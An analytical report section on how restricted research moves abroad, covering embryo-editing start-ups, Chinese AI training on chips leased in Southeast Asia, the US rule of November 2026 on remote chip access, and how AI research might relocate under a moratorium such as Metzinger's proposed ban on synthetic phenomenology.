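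Such a clinic could have served couples whose own countries banned embryo editing, as Czech clinics serve German women who need donated eggs. But China's 2003 guidelines also applied in Hainan, so the partners would have needed an exemption or officials willing not to enforce them. Nobody has published a business plan that explains how they meant to get either.

AP's *6 months later, gene-edited babies stir new interest, debate* reported in 2019 that a fertility clinic in Dubai had emailed He Jiankui to ask for training in gene editing. AP learned this from Hurlbut, who had stayed in touch with him.

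### American companies in 2025 and 2026

Several American start-ups took up embryo editing in 2025. Newer methods had made the science look more promising, including base editing, which changes single letters of DNA and should cause fewer accidental mutations than the CRISPR technique used in Shenzhen. Private money also mattered, because the NIH does not normally support embryo research. Paula Amato, who studies embryo editing at Oregon Health & Science University, told NPR in *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* that funding from the technology industry would be welcome.

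Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *This startup wants to edit embryos* (Sharma, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company was looking at places such as the United Arab Emirates because of the American ban. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington says it will not start human trials until it has established that the method is safe.

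Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, started Manhattan Genomics in New York with Eriona Hysolli, who had worked at a company that aims to revive extinct animals. Tie had briefly been married to He Jiankui, and she says he has no part in her companies. She promised that Manhattan Genomics would work only on preventing disease.

Chase Denecke, chief executive of the California company Bootstrap Bio, said on a podcast that he wanted to go beyond preventing illness and make people's lives better. The company was reportedly interested in Honduras. NPR mentioned that people in the field had talked about trying embryo editing in Próspera, a city on a Honduran island with looser rules for biotechnology firms.

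Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* attributes this to money and internal conflict. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Tie blamed a conflict between Manhattan Genomics' founders, so the shortage of money was probably Bootstrap Bio's problem. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described Bootstrap Bio as still looking for investors six months before it stopped work.

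| Company | Location abroad mentioned in reports | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | United Arab Emirates | Working in San Francisco |
| Bootstrap Bio | Honduras | Closed in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | None | Closed in March 2026 |
| Origin Genomics, Tie's next company | None | Working in New York |

NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics. The company's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases in their families, to test which gene editors can correct the mutations. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the budget clause and convince regulators in other countries.

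Both surviving companies can do their research in the United States because the clause stops the FDA from considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but does not stop a company from editing embryos in a dish with private money. If Preventive goes to the United Arab Emirates, it could keep most of its scientists in San Francisco and treat patients abroad. It would probably have to edit the patients' embryos abroad too, because the FDA's objection to Zhang's export would also apply to edited embryos.

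No company has reported starting a pregnancy abroad, so the American ban is not yet known to have moved any of this work there. The two closures are poor evidence that the ban stopped work, since neither company had got far enough to need permission for a pregnancy.

### What else held the companies back

Embryo editing is not ready, because a gene editor can change the wrong part of the genome, or alter some cells of an embryo and miss others, which is called mosaicism. When doctors edit a patient's liver or blood cells, they can limit the effects of such errors to that patient, but an error in an embryo can reach every cell and pass to the next generation. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) summarises a Nature article in which scientists including Huang Junjiu, who led the first embryo-editing experiment, considered current tools unsuitable for clinical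 use. At the time, neither Preventive nor Manhattan Genomics had named a disease to target or chosen a technique.

Mitochondrial replacement spread to commercial clinics partly because embryologists could already do it and patients were having babies. Embryo editing is less developed, so a clinic in Dubai would have no comparable service to sell even with full legal permission. He Jiankui went ahead with a poor technique, so immature technology does not stop everyone, but it matters to companies that have promised investors and the public that they will wait for evidence.

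The number of customers who need the service is also small. *Gene-edited babies are the future* points out that couples can already avoid most inherited diseases by testing IVF embryos and choosing a healthy one. If one parent carries a single faulty copy of a gene that causes disease on its own, each embryo has a one in two chance of escaping it. The chance that every embryo is affected falls quickly as their number rises:

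- two embryos: 1 in 4
- four embryos: 1 in 16
- ten embryos: 1 in 1,024

Only in rare cases, such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis, do couples have no chance of finding a healthy embryo through testing. Couples with few embryos may also find no healthy one, or may find one and lose the pregnancy. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who live in New York, had one healthy embryo after several rounds of IVF, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. Nicole had inherited a condition that causes bowel cancer. The couple have since given three embryos with the condition to Origin and invested in the company.

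For a couple like the Ezras, editing could make affected embryos usable, but another round of IVF, which doctors already understand, can also produce more embryos. A company that wants a larger market has to sell enhancement, as Bootstrap Bio proposed. Most traits those customers want depend on many genes, and changing many genes at once creates more chances for error. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, suspects that enhancement is the whole industry's real goal. Tie denies that it is Origin's.

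Embryos for research are scarce too. Tie showed NPR four storage tubes that could hold up to ten embryos each. Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing one embryo might cost only a few thousand dollars. However, showing that the result is safe requires many embryos, animal studies and years of follow-up. Bootstrap Bio could not have reduced most of these costs by moving to Honduras.

The companies also depend on people whose careers are elsewhere. In 2025 three industry and scientific bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year halt to heritable editing. Smith and Hunt (2026) repeat the case in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, arguing that there is little medical need, safety is unproven, and questions of ethics and governance are unresolved. Hunt is chief executive of one of these bodies, and its members have a commercial reason to fear that a scandal over gene-edited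 babies would damage gene therapy for existing patients. Some scientists have joined the companies anyway. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, for instance, left embryo-editing research at Oregon Health & Science University in 2025 to help start another company, e184 Repro.

Fewer countries are willing to host this work than the talk of Dubai and Próspera suggests. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which none allowed heritable editing, 70 had clear policies against it, and up to 26 therefore had no clear ban. A government with no rule can write one quickly after a scandal, as China did in 2003 and several Asian countries did with surrogacy. A company that spent $30 million on a base in such a country could lose the right to work there within months.

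Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, told NPR in September 2026 that she feared "genome-editing tourism" would come next. If Origin or Preventive showed that its editors worked safely, the non-legal obstacles would shrink. Foreign clinics could hire trained embryologists, and couples like the Ezras could travel for treatment as fertility patients already do. If Congress still kept its ban, the American companies would have a method to sell but could not legally treat American patients.

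## Chinese AI training in foreign data centres

Chinese AI companies have already moved part of their work to foreign data centres, whereas embryo-editing companies have only talked about working abroad. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal values until it predicts its training data well, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Most developers prefer chips from the American company Nvidia, but the United States restricts sales of these chips to China. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally lease the same chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. This use of foreign data centres is the closest observed case of AI development moving in response to a rule.

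### What the chip controls covered

According to Asia Times, the Biden administration banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in October 2022 and added the A800 and H800 a year later. Nvidia still sold the H20, a weaker chip it made only for the Chinese market, but in April 2025 the Trump administration moved to restrict that too.

Chinese companies could not avoid the ban by buying chips through a foreign branch. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule barred chip exports to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, confirmed in May 2026 that this applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries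 anywhere. A Chinese company's Singapore office therefore needed a licence to buy an H100, but the rule contained nothing about renting one.

The United States loosened the sales ban slightly in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell models. The change seems to have brought little work back to China. The Chinese authorities asked technology companies to consider domestic chips first, and in August Nvidia said its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero. Chinese companies that leased chips in Malaysia were therefore avoiding their own government's preferences as well as the American controls.

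### How a lease worked

Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes an arrangement for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Leases of this kind worked as follows:

1. A company from outside China bought the chips and remained their owner. In ByteDance's case this was Aolani Cloud, which a group of investors set up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands.
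2. The owner installed the chips in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Exporting them there did not normally require an American licence.
3. The Chinese customer leased computing time. It had no ownership of the chips or claim on them.
4. The customer sent its training data to the data centre, usually over a network. In one case that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with the data on hard drives and rented about 300 Nvidia servers.
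5. The chips trained the model, and the customer copied the result back to China. A trained model is a computer file, and the chip controls did not stop it from crossing the border.

The lease was legal because American export law treated computing time as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that a company selling computing time "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies had relied on this view for almost twenty years. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before the rule took effect, that it would not enforce it.

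*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a 2025 Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, notes that Chinese law bars companies from sending private data out of the country. When a developer adapted a model to a Chinese client's own records, it therefore had to do that work in China.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. They said offshore training had risen steadily since the H20 restriction of April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models ranked among the best in the world at the time. Singapore and Malaysia had the region's largest clusters of data centres.

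The H20 restriction probably sped up a practice that had already begun. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, two months before the restriction. Companies had been unable to buy the H100 for use in China since 2022, so they already had a reason to lease it. The restriction then removed the main Nvidia chip they could still buy.

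Some of this computing would have gone abroad under any rules. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It wanted its Malaysian cluster partly to serve customers overseas, and it has good reason to run a chatbot near its users. Only the work that ByteDance would otherwise have done in China moved because of the controls, and the company has not published how much that was.

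DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, trained its models in China. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans took effect, and that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters. If so, DeepSeek resembles the American laboratories that already had stem cells in 2001 and kept working while others waited. The Decoder cites a conflicting report in The Information that DeepSeek also used thousands of Blackwell chips, which were illegal to export to China.

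### How much compute Chinese companies rented

The Wall Street Journal's sources put the cost of the hardware for ByteDance's Malaysian cluster at more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said it then had about $100 million of hardware, and it was unclear who would pay for the expansion. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two other deals. The table converts each deal into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power, using The National Law Review's approximate figures for each chip.

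| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | 82,000 | Planned in 2026, from anonymous sources |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200 | 16,000 | Under consideration in 2026, from an unconfirmed report |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200 | 34,000 | Agreed in December 2025 for $1.2 billion |
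| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | 5,000 | In use in November 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal |

The B200 is a Blackwell chip, and the last row treats INF Tech's chips as similarly powerful. The four total about 137,000 H100-equivalents, including the two that may never have been built.

Researchers know fairly well how much physical compute China produced and acquired in 2025, but not how much it gets from cloud providers, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up likely demand. A separate count of chip supplies gave nearly the same answer, but the author admits that the demand count involved a good deal of guesswork. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October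 2026 that remote access through overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

Smuggling is a separate, illegal route. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that it brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

Trade figures also suggest a large shift. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, JPMorgan noted that customers with Singapore addresses accounted for 8% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls and 22% in the years after. But an invoice address does not show where the chips went or who used them, and American cloud companies were also building data centres in the region.

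None of these figures gives a displacement rate, because nobody has separated the rented compute that replaced training in China from compute for overseas customers. The rate also depends on how much training the controls stopped in China, and that depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the general permission to lease. It took effect on 19 November 2026, although the public can comment until 19 January. It has four main parts:

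- **Large rentals:** a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200 chips would exceed the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was about 108 times that size.
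- **Existing rentals:** data centres that already provide this much compute must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- **Five countries:** advanced chips need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month.
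- **Exception:** companies may still rent chips for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

The limit is low enough to cover leases far too small for training a leading model. BIS also counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting a training run across sites. If a data centre's operator refuses to name its customers, the supplier must presume a violation unless it can resolve the doubt.

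Lawyers question parts of the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS lobbied Congress for a law on remote access, apparently thinking it needed one, and has now acted without it. BIS also says that since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence for chips going to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such statements about past deals "contestable". If courts accept BIS's position, some leases that both sides believed were legal were violations.

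The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its lease in Malaysia could therefore try to rent chips in Texas. Tan expected, six months before the rule, that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this. Until the rule, Chinese companies had probably preferred to rent in other countries because the US government can monitor them more easily on its own territory.

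The Remote Access Security Act would close both routes by giving BIS power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by the start of December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Another of these bills, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are.

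### The first weeks under the new rule

Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, according to CNA. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on four unnamed people, reports that all three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips and may move as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them. Among smaller developers, Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

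These delays are better evidence that training had moved abroad than any count of chips. If the leased data centres had only served customers abroad, losing them would not hold up the next model. But companies have a reason to blame a foreign rule for a late product, and most of the reported effects are still forecasts because the rule had been in force for only two weeks.

Chinese chips cannot immediately fill the gap, because factories in China can't meet demand and the new rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Three of Reuters' sources said total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies is expected to slow. Some training will therefore return to China, some will be delayed, and some may never happen.

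The host countries are losing business as well. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites official figures showing that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might not be built. Operators had reserved electricity years ahead, and he said half of it was for Chinese clients.

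*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia it is temporarily suspending shipments. *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* (Mint) reports that the company has also indicated it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Surrogacy agencies could move to Cambodia when Thailand shut them out, but a data centre operator that moves from Malaysia to another country still needs Nvidia's chips and remains subject to the American rule.

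### Arguments for and against closing the gap

Supporters of controls on leasing argue that banning the sale of a chip makes little sense if Chinese companies can still use it over the internet. Some military systems need chips on site, but Tan notes that rented chips are enough to train leading models or analyse intelligence. Supporters also expect the controls to protect American AI companies, which have spent billions of dollars on models that Chinese rivals could match sooner with the same hardware. They hope the controls will strengthen Washington's position in trade talks, because an offer to license sales of the H200 is worth little to a company that can rent something better in Johor.

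The first argument against controls on rented compute is that the United States can cut off access only once, and doing so early would lose it the threat for later and give China another reason to make its own chips. The budget changes at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance fit this prediction, but they also fit the supporters' claim that controls slow Chinese developers down, since industry executives expect the chips these companies are moving to will delay their models. Which effect matters more depends on how soon Chinese factories catch up, and analysts quoted by Reuters saw no assurance that they would.

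China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need. Both governments later suspended their measures for a year. The Chinese government has called the November rule "economic coercion".

Enforcement is another weakness. Customers can hide behind shell companies, and BIS already struggles to police shipments of physical chips, so most of the checking falls to data centre operators. Tan warns that the cost of checking could push operators in Southeast Asia towards Chinese hardware, although China currently has few chips to export. Leasing also had an intelligence benefit, because American agencies can legally demand information about foreign customers from American cloud companies. They would lose this information about Chinese AI work if those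 customers left.

Tan adds that some individual leases were small. INF Tech could adapt an existing model with its 2,300 chips, but would need far more to train a new leading one. This argument applies less to leases the size of ByteDance's, which would have given one customer more than fifteen times as many chips.

### How far the case applies to restrictions on research

The American controls restrict hardware, and no government prohibited the training itself. A Chinese company could lawfully train any model on chips it already had, as DeepSeek reportedly did. The controls were closer to Bush's limits on stem cell funding than to Germany's ban, because they withheld something researchers needed but left the research legal. In the biomedical cases a government restricted its own scientists, whereas here American rules pushed Chinese work from China to Malaysia.

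China's government wanted Chinese companies to keep training AI models. It limited the export of private data and pressed companies to buy domestic chips, but it had no reason to punish Alibaba for training Qwen in Singapore. A government that opposed a kind of AI research could inspect its companies, prosecute their managers, or threaten their licences, as Turkey does with fertility clinics.

Most importantly, the staff could stay at home. An engineer in Hangzhou did not need a visa, a new employer or a new laboratory to use a chip in Johor, and only data and a finished model had to cross the border. Leasing chips abroad is more like British couples sending embryo data to American companies than like Nakauchi's move to Stanford. The leases show that compute can move within months when someone else has already built the data centre, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI researchers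 would emigrate. A lease also would not help an engineer whose own country had banned the research. Someone in Berlin who ran a banned experiment on a computer in Malaysia would still be working in Germany, and could face the same legal risk as a German biologist who helps a foreign team derive a stem cell line.

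## How readily AI research would move under a partial moratorium

A moratorium on a kind of AI research would be a different test from the American chip controls, because some governments would want the work to stop. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the best-known proposal of this sort, calling for a worldwide halt to synthetic phenomenology, research that aims to create conscious experience in artificial systems or knowingly risks doing so. No government has adopted his proposal.

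### Metzinger's proposed halt until 2050

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, reasons as follows:

1. Nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, least of all when the increase could be enormous and irreversible.
2. A conscious machine might suffer, and such machines could one day outnumber humans.
3. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to anything other than brains, so nobody can calculate the risk.
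4. It is unethical to run a risk of this size that nobody can calculate.

He therefore wants a global ban, provisionally until 2050. He also wants governments to fund research on suffering, which could end the ban early, extend it or narrow it. Narrowing might be possible because he thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, be capable of states that it wants to end, and be unable to experience those states as mere representations. Engineers could prevent suffering by reliably blocking any one of these.

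The ban would clearly cover scientists who set out to build a conscious machine. In a later chapter, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, Metzinger gives examples, including a 2017 article in Science by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues on whether machines could be conscious. Work that only "knowingly risks" consciousness is harder to identify. The ban would apply to a company training a large language model to answer customers' questions only if its staff believed the model might become conscious, which would give the company a reason not to investigate the possibility.

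Metzinger's 2021 paper calls for a global ban but does not say what should happen if some countries refuse to join. He puts much of the responsibility on researchers because he distrusts political institutions. He sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and writes that the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw long-term risks as bad for marketing.

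In the later chapter, Metzinger recommends that the EU ban the research on its own territory and seek international agreements. He argues that safety standards for AI research work only if they bind every country that invests in it, because companies will otherwise very likely move the research to countries with low standards, much as they avoid tax. He considers a global agreement highly unlikely and admits that it would be dishonest to present his proposed ban as achievable in any realistic time.

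Moving AI research abroad is harder than moving a company's tax residence. A company can register in Bermuda without moving its business, but an AI developer has to find chips, electricity and skilled staff in the host country or gain access to them from home.

Metzinger's critics have mostly attacked the case for a ban rather than which countries it would cover. Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, accuses him of a category error for treating imaginary machines as if they shared the properties of living creatures. Krzanowski also attributes to him the view that every conscious system suffers, but Metzinger describes conscious systems that could not suffer. Krzanowski makes a stronger argument that speculation is a poor basis for an industrial ban. Metzinger sees the same lack of knowledge as a reason for one, and they would still disagree about this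 if every country joined.

### Chips, electricity and buildings

AI companies rank compute first among the inputs to AI research. Anthropic calls it "the most important ingredient" for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Chhabra (2025), who presented Anthropic's views to the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that governments can control. People who expect a partial halt to fail often go further and assume that AI research needs only compute, which anyone with a network connection can rent.

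That argument depends on how hard compute is to replace as well as how useful it is. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia within months, but a country cut off from Nvidia needs years to build a substitute. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also run on unstable and poorly documented software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

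The type of chip matters too. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* distinguishes chips that can train a frontier model from those that can only run a finished one or power a laptop. Chinese chips are gradually taking on more training work. A Huawei-led team says it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from its main body of data.

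China has no comparable shortage of electricity. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) describes Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with 89 data centres operating or planned. Power there costs about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing. New data centres in the area usually take 12–18 months to build, compared with 18–24 months in the United States.

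The largest AI data centres are all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The five largest planned sites are also American, led by a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch doesn't track every site, but it sets a lower size threshold for sites outside the United States, so its search should not have favoured American ones.

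Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only about 7% of its computing capacity, because Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Horinger's.

Other measures of the balance between the two countries vary widely.

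| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre capacity in operation | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 |
| Spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 forecast | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 to 1 |
| Compute available to leading AI developers | | | 16 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |

The capacity figures come from Világgazdaság. The spending and investment figures come from *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), which notes that Chinese government funds make the investment comparison unreliable. The estimate for leading developers comes from the Institute for Progress, as cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and includes compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. The gap is smallest in data centre capacity, probably because that measure includes buildings full of weaker chips.

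Companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a method note for Epoch's data. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 2.8 million for China is about a seventh of that, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same chips.

The effect of a partial moratorium depends on which countries join. A halt in the EU alone would stop little frontier training, and European developers could rent capacity in the United States. A halt in the United States would cover most of the world's largest training sites, and no other country could quickly replace them.

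### Staff, data, money and customers

Frontier training needs engineers who have run such projects. They can move more easily than biologists because they have no animals or cell cultures to take. A company with offices in several countries can transfer its own staff, although they still need visas and may not want to move their families. In Levine's survey, the heads of stem cell laboratories cared more about collaborators at the new institution than about state funding. AI researchers who left San Francisco would also leave collaborators behind. A small experiment needs only one or two people, and a colleague abroad may already have the skills to run it.

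Data is the easiest input to move, except for personal records that privacy law keeps in a country. Leading American developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, but the sellers often offer them to others for much less some months later, according to ChinaTalk.

Chinese developers also collect answers from American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with its models to one campaign by Alibaba, and says that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data harvested by 90–99%. A developer in a host country that relies on distillation would be worse off if the home country stopped producing better models to copy.

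Investors can move money abroad quickly, but few could pay for a frontier laboratory. The four largest American cloud companies spent $413 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). Most of that money comes from companies whose headquarters, shareholders and other businesses are in the United States. A government could threaten a company's domestic businesses if the company continued the banned work abroad.

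Customers are the hardest to move. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they developed them, so a company that moved its laboratory to Dubai would still have to comply if it sold there. This gives a large market influence over work done abroad, much as a leading journal has over scientists who want to publish in it. But a consciousness experiment may have no customers, and Metzinger warns that suffering could become profitable if it made machines learn faster.

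### A small experiment on machine consciousness

Some researchers already study whether language models can observe their own internal states. *The pain axis*, a study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg cited in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), reports that models represent harm directed at themselves and act to relieve it, though none of this research establishes that the models feel anything.

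Suppose a researcher in a country with a moratorium downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained values. She retrains it to continuously model its own state and to avoid certain internal conditions, because a theory predicts that this combination produces suffering. Metzinger's ban would cover her project, since she knowingly risks creating consciousness.

A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, which is enough to hold it. Assume that the experiment takes two weeks. Epoch's figures for Horinger allow a rough estimate of the cost:

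1. The site cost about $6.4 billion and provides the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about $79,000 for each.
2. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is about $2.25 an hour.
3. If the owner doubles this to cover electricity, staff, idle time and profit, the rent is $4.50 an hour.
4. Eight chips for 336 hours make 2,688 chip-hours, which cost about $12,100.

This is probably on the high side. The hardware for ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would cost less than half as much per H100-equivalent. Electricity would add little to the cost. At Horinger each H100-equivalent uses about 2.1 kilowatts, so the experiment would need some 5,600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $300 at Ulanqab's prices and $660 at Beijing's.

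University departments and many individuals could pay that. The researcher could rent the chips from another country, as British couples have their embryo data analysed abroad, though that might not protect her from prosecution at home. She could also send the plan to a foreign colleague, or ignore the law and rent chips at home. Her computing job would look like any other two-week retraining of a model, so the company that owns the chips would have no reason to report it.

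A licensing rule based on cluster size would not cover her either. The American rule of November 2026 sets its limit for Chinese customers at about 334 B200 chips, roughly a hundred times the computing power she needs.

A law could still constrain her through people who know what she is doing. Ethics committees and funders could refuse the project, colleagues could report it, and journals could reject the paper. This can easily fail, as it did with He Jiankui's confidants. But most scientists who want a career need to publish, and would lose much of the benefit of work they had to hide.

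A survey of author addresses on papers would probably show little displacement under a partial moratorium. Some researchers would drop the restricted work, and others would continue it quietly at home without publishing. Foreign laboratories could take over the subject without anyone moving.

### A frontier training run

If the United States stopped a US company from training a frontier model on 300 megawatts for 100 days, the company would look for a host country that has its own chips and electricity.

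At Horinger's cost of about $38 million per megawatt, a 300-megawatt site would cost about $11 billion. Electricity for the whole run would cost about $38 million at Ulanqab's prices and $85 million at Beijing's, less than 1% of the construction cost in either case. The price of electricity therefore matters less than whether a host country has 300 megawatts to spare.

Building a data center would take longer than the training run itself. Huawei started clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and had its first building, at 42 megawatts, running 20 months later. The site reached 170 megawatts after 34 months, and Epoch AI expects it to pass 300 in early 2028, more than four years after work began. American companies build faster, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. Even at that speed, the company would fall behind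 competitors that already had a site.

The company would also need chips. At Horinger's efficiency, 300 megawatts would run Huawei chips equivalent to about 143,000 H100s. The same power would run Nvidia's newest chips equivalent to about 360,000, so a training run that takes 100 days on Nvidia's chips would take about 250 on Huawei's, assuming that the software worked equally well. Access to Nvidia's chips would depend on American export rules, which a government that had just banned the training could tighten.

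Leasing an existing site would avoid the wait for construction. But the largest foreign lease described so far, ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, would provide less than a quarter of the compute needed. American companies could use their own foreign sites unless the law covered their work abroad. If it did, and was enforced through their headquarters, they would have few places to move their research.

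The answer would be different if the home country were Germany. A German company could rent capacity in Texas or Indiana, where the sites are already running, and its main difficulty would be paying for it. Staff who used that capacity from Germany might still break German law, so the company would have to move some of them to the United States or hire a team there.

### When compute needs fall

AI researchers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given result, so a run that needs a guarded campus today may later fit on a small rented cluster. The rate of this reduction is uncertain, so the table assumes two rates, both starting from a run that uses 360,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days.

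| Year | H100-equivalents if needs fall to a third each year | H100-equivalents if needs halve each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| 2028 | 40,000 | 90,000 |
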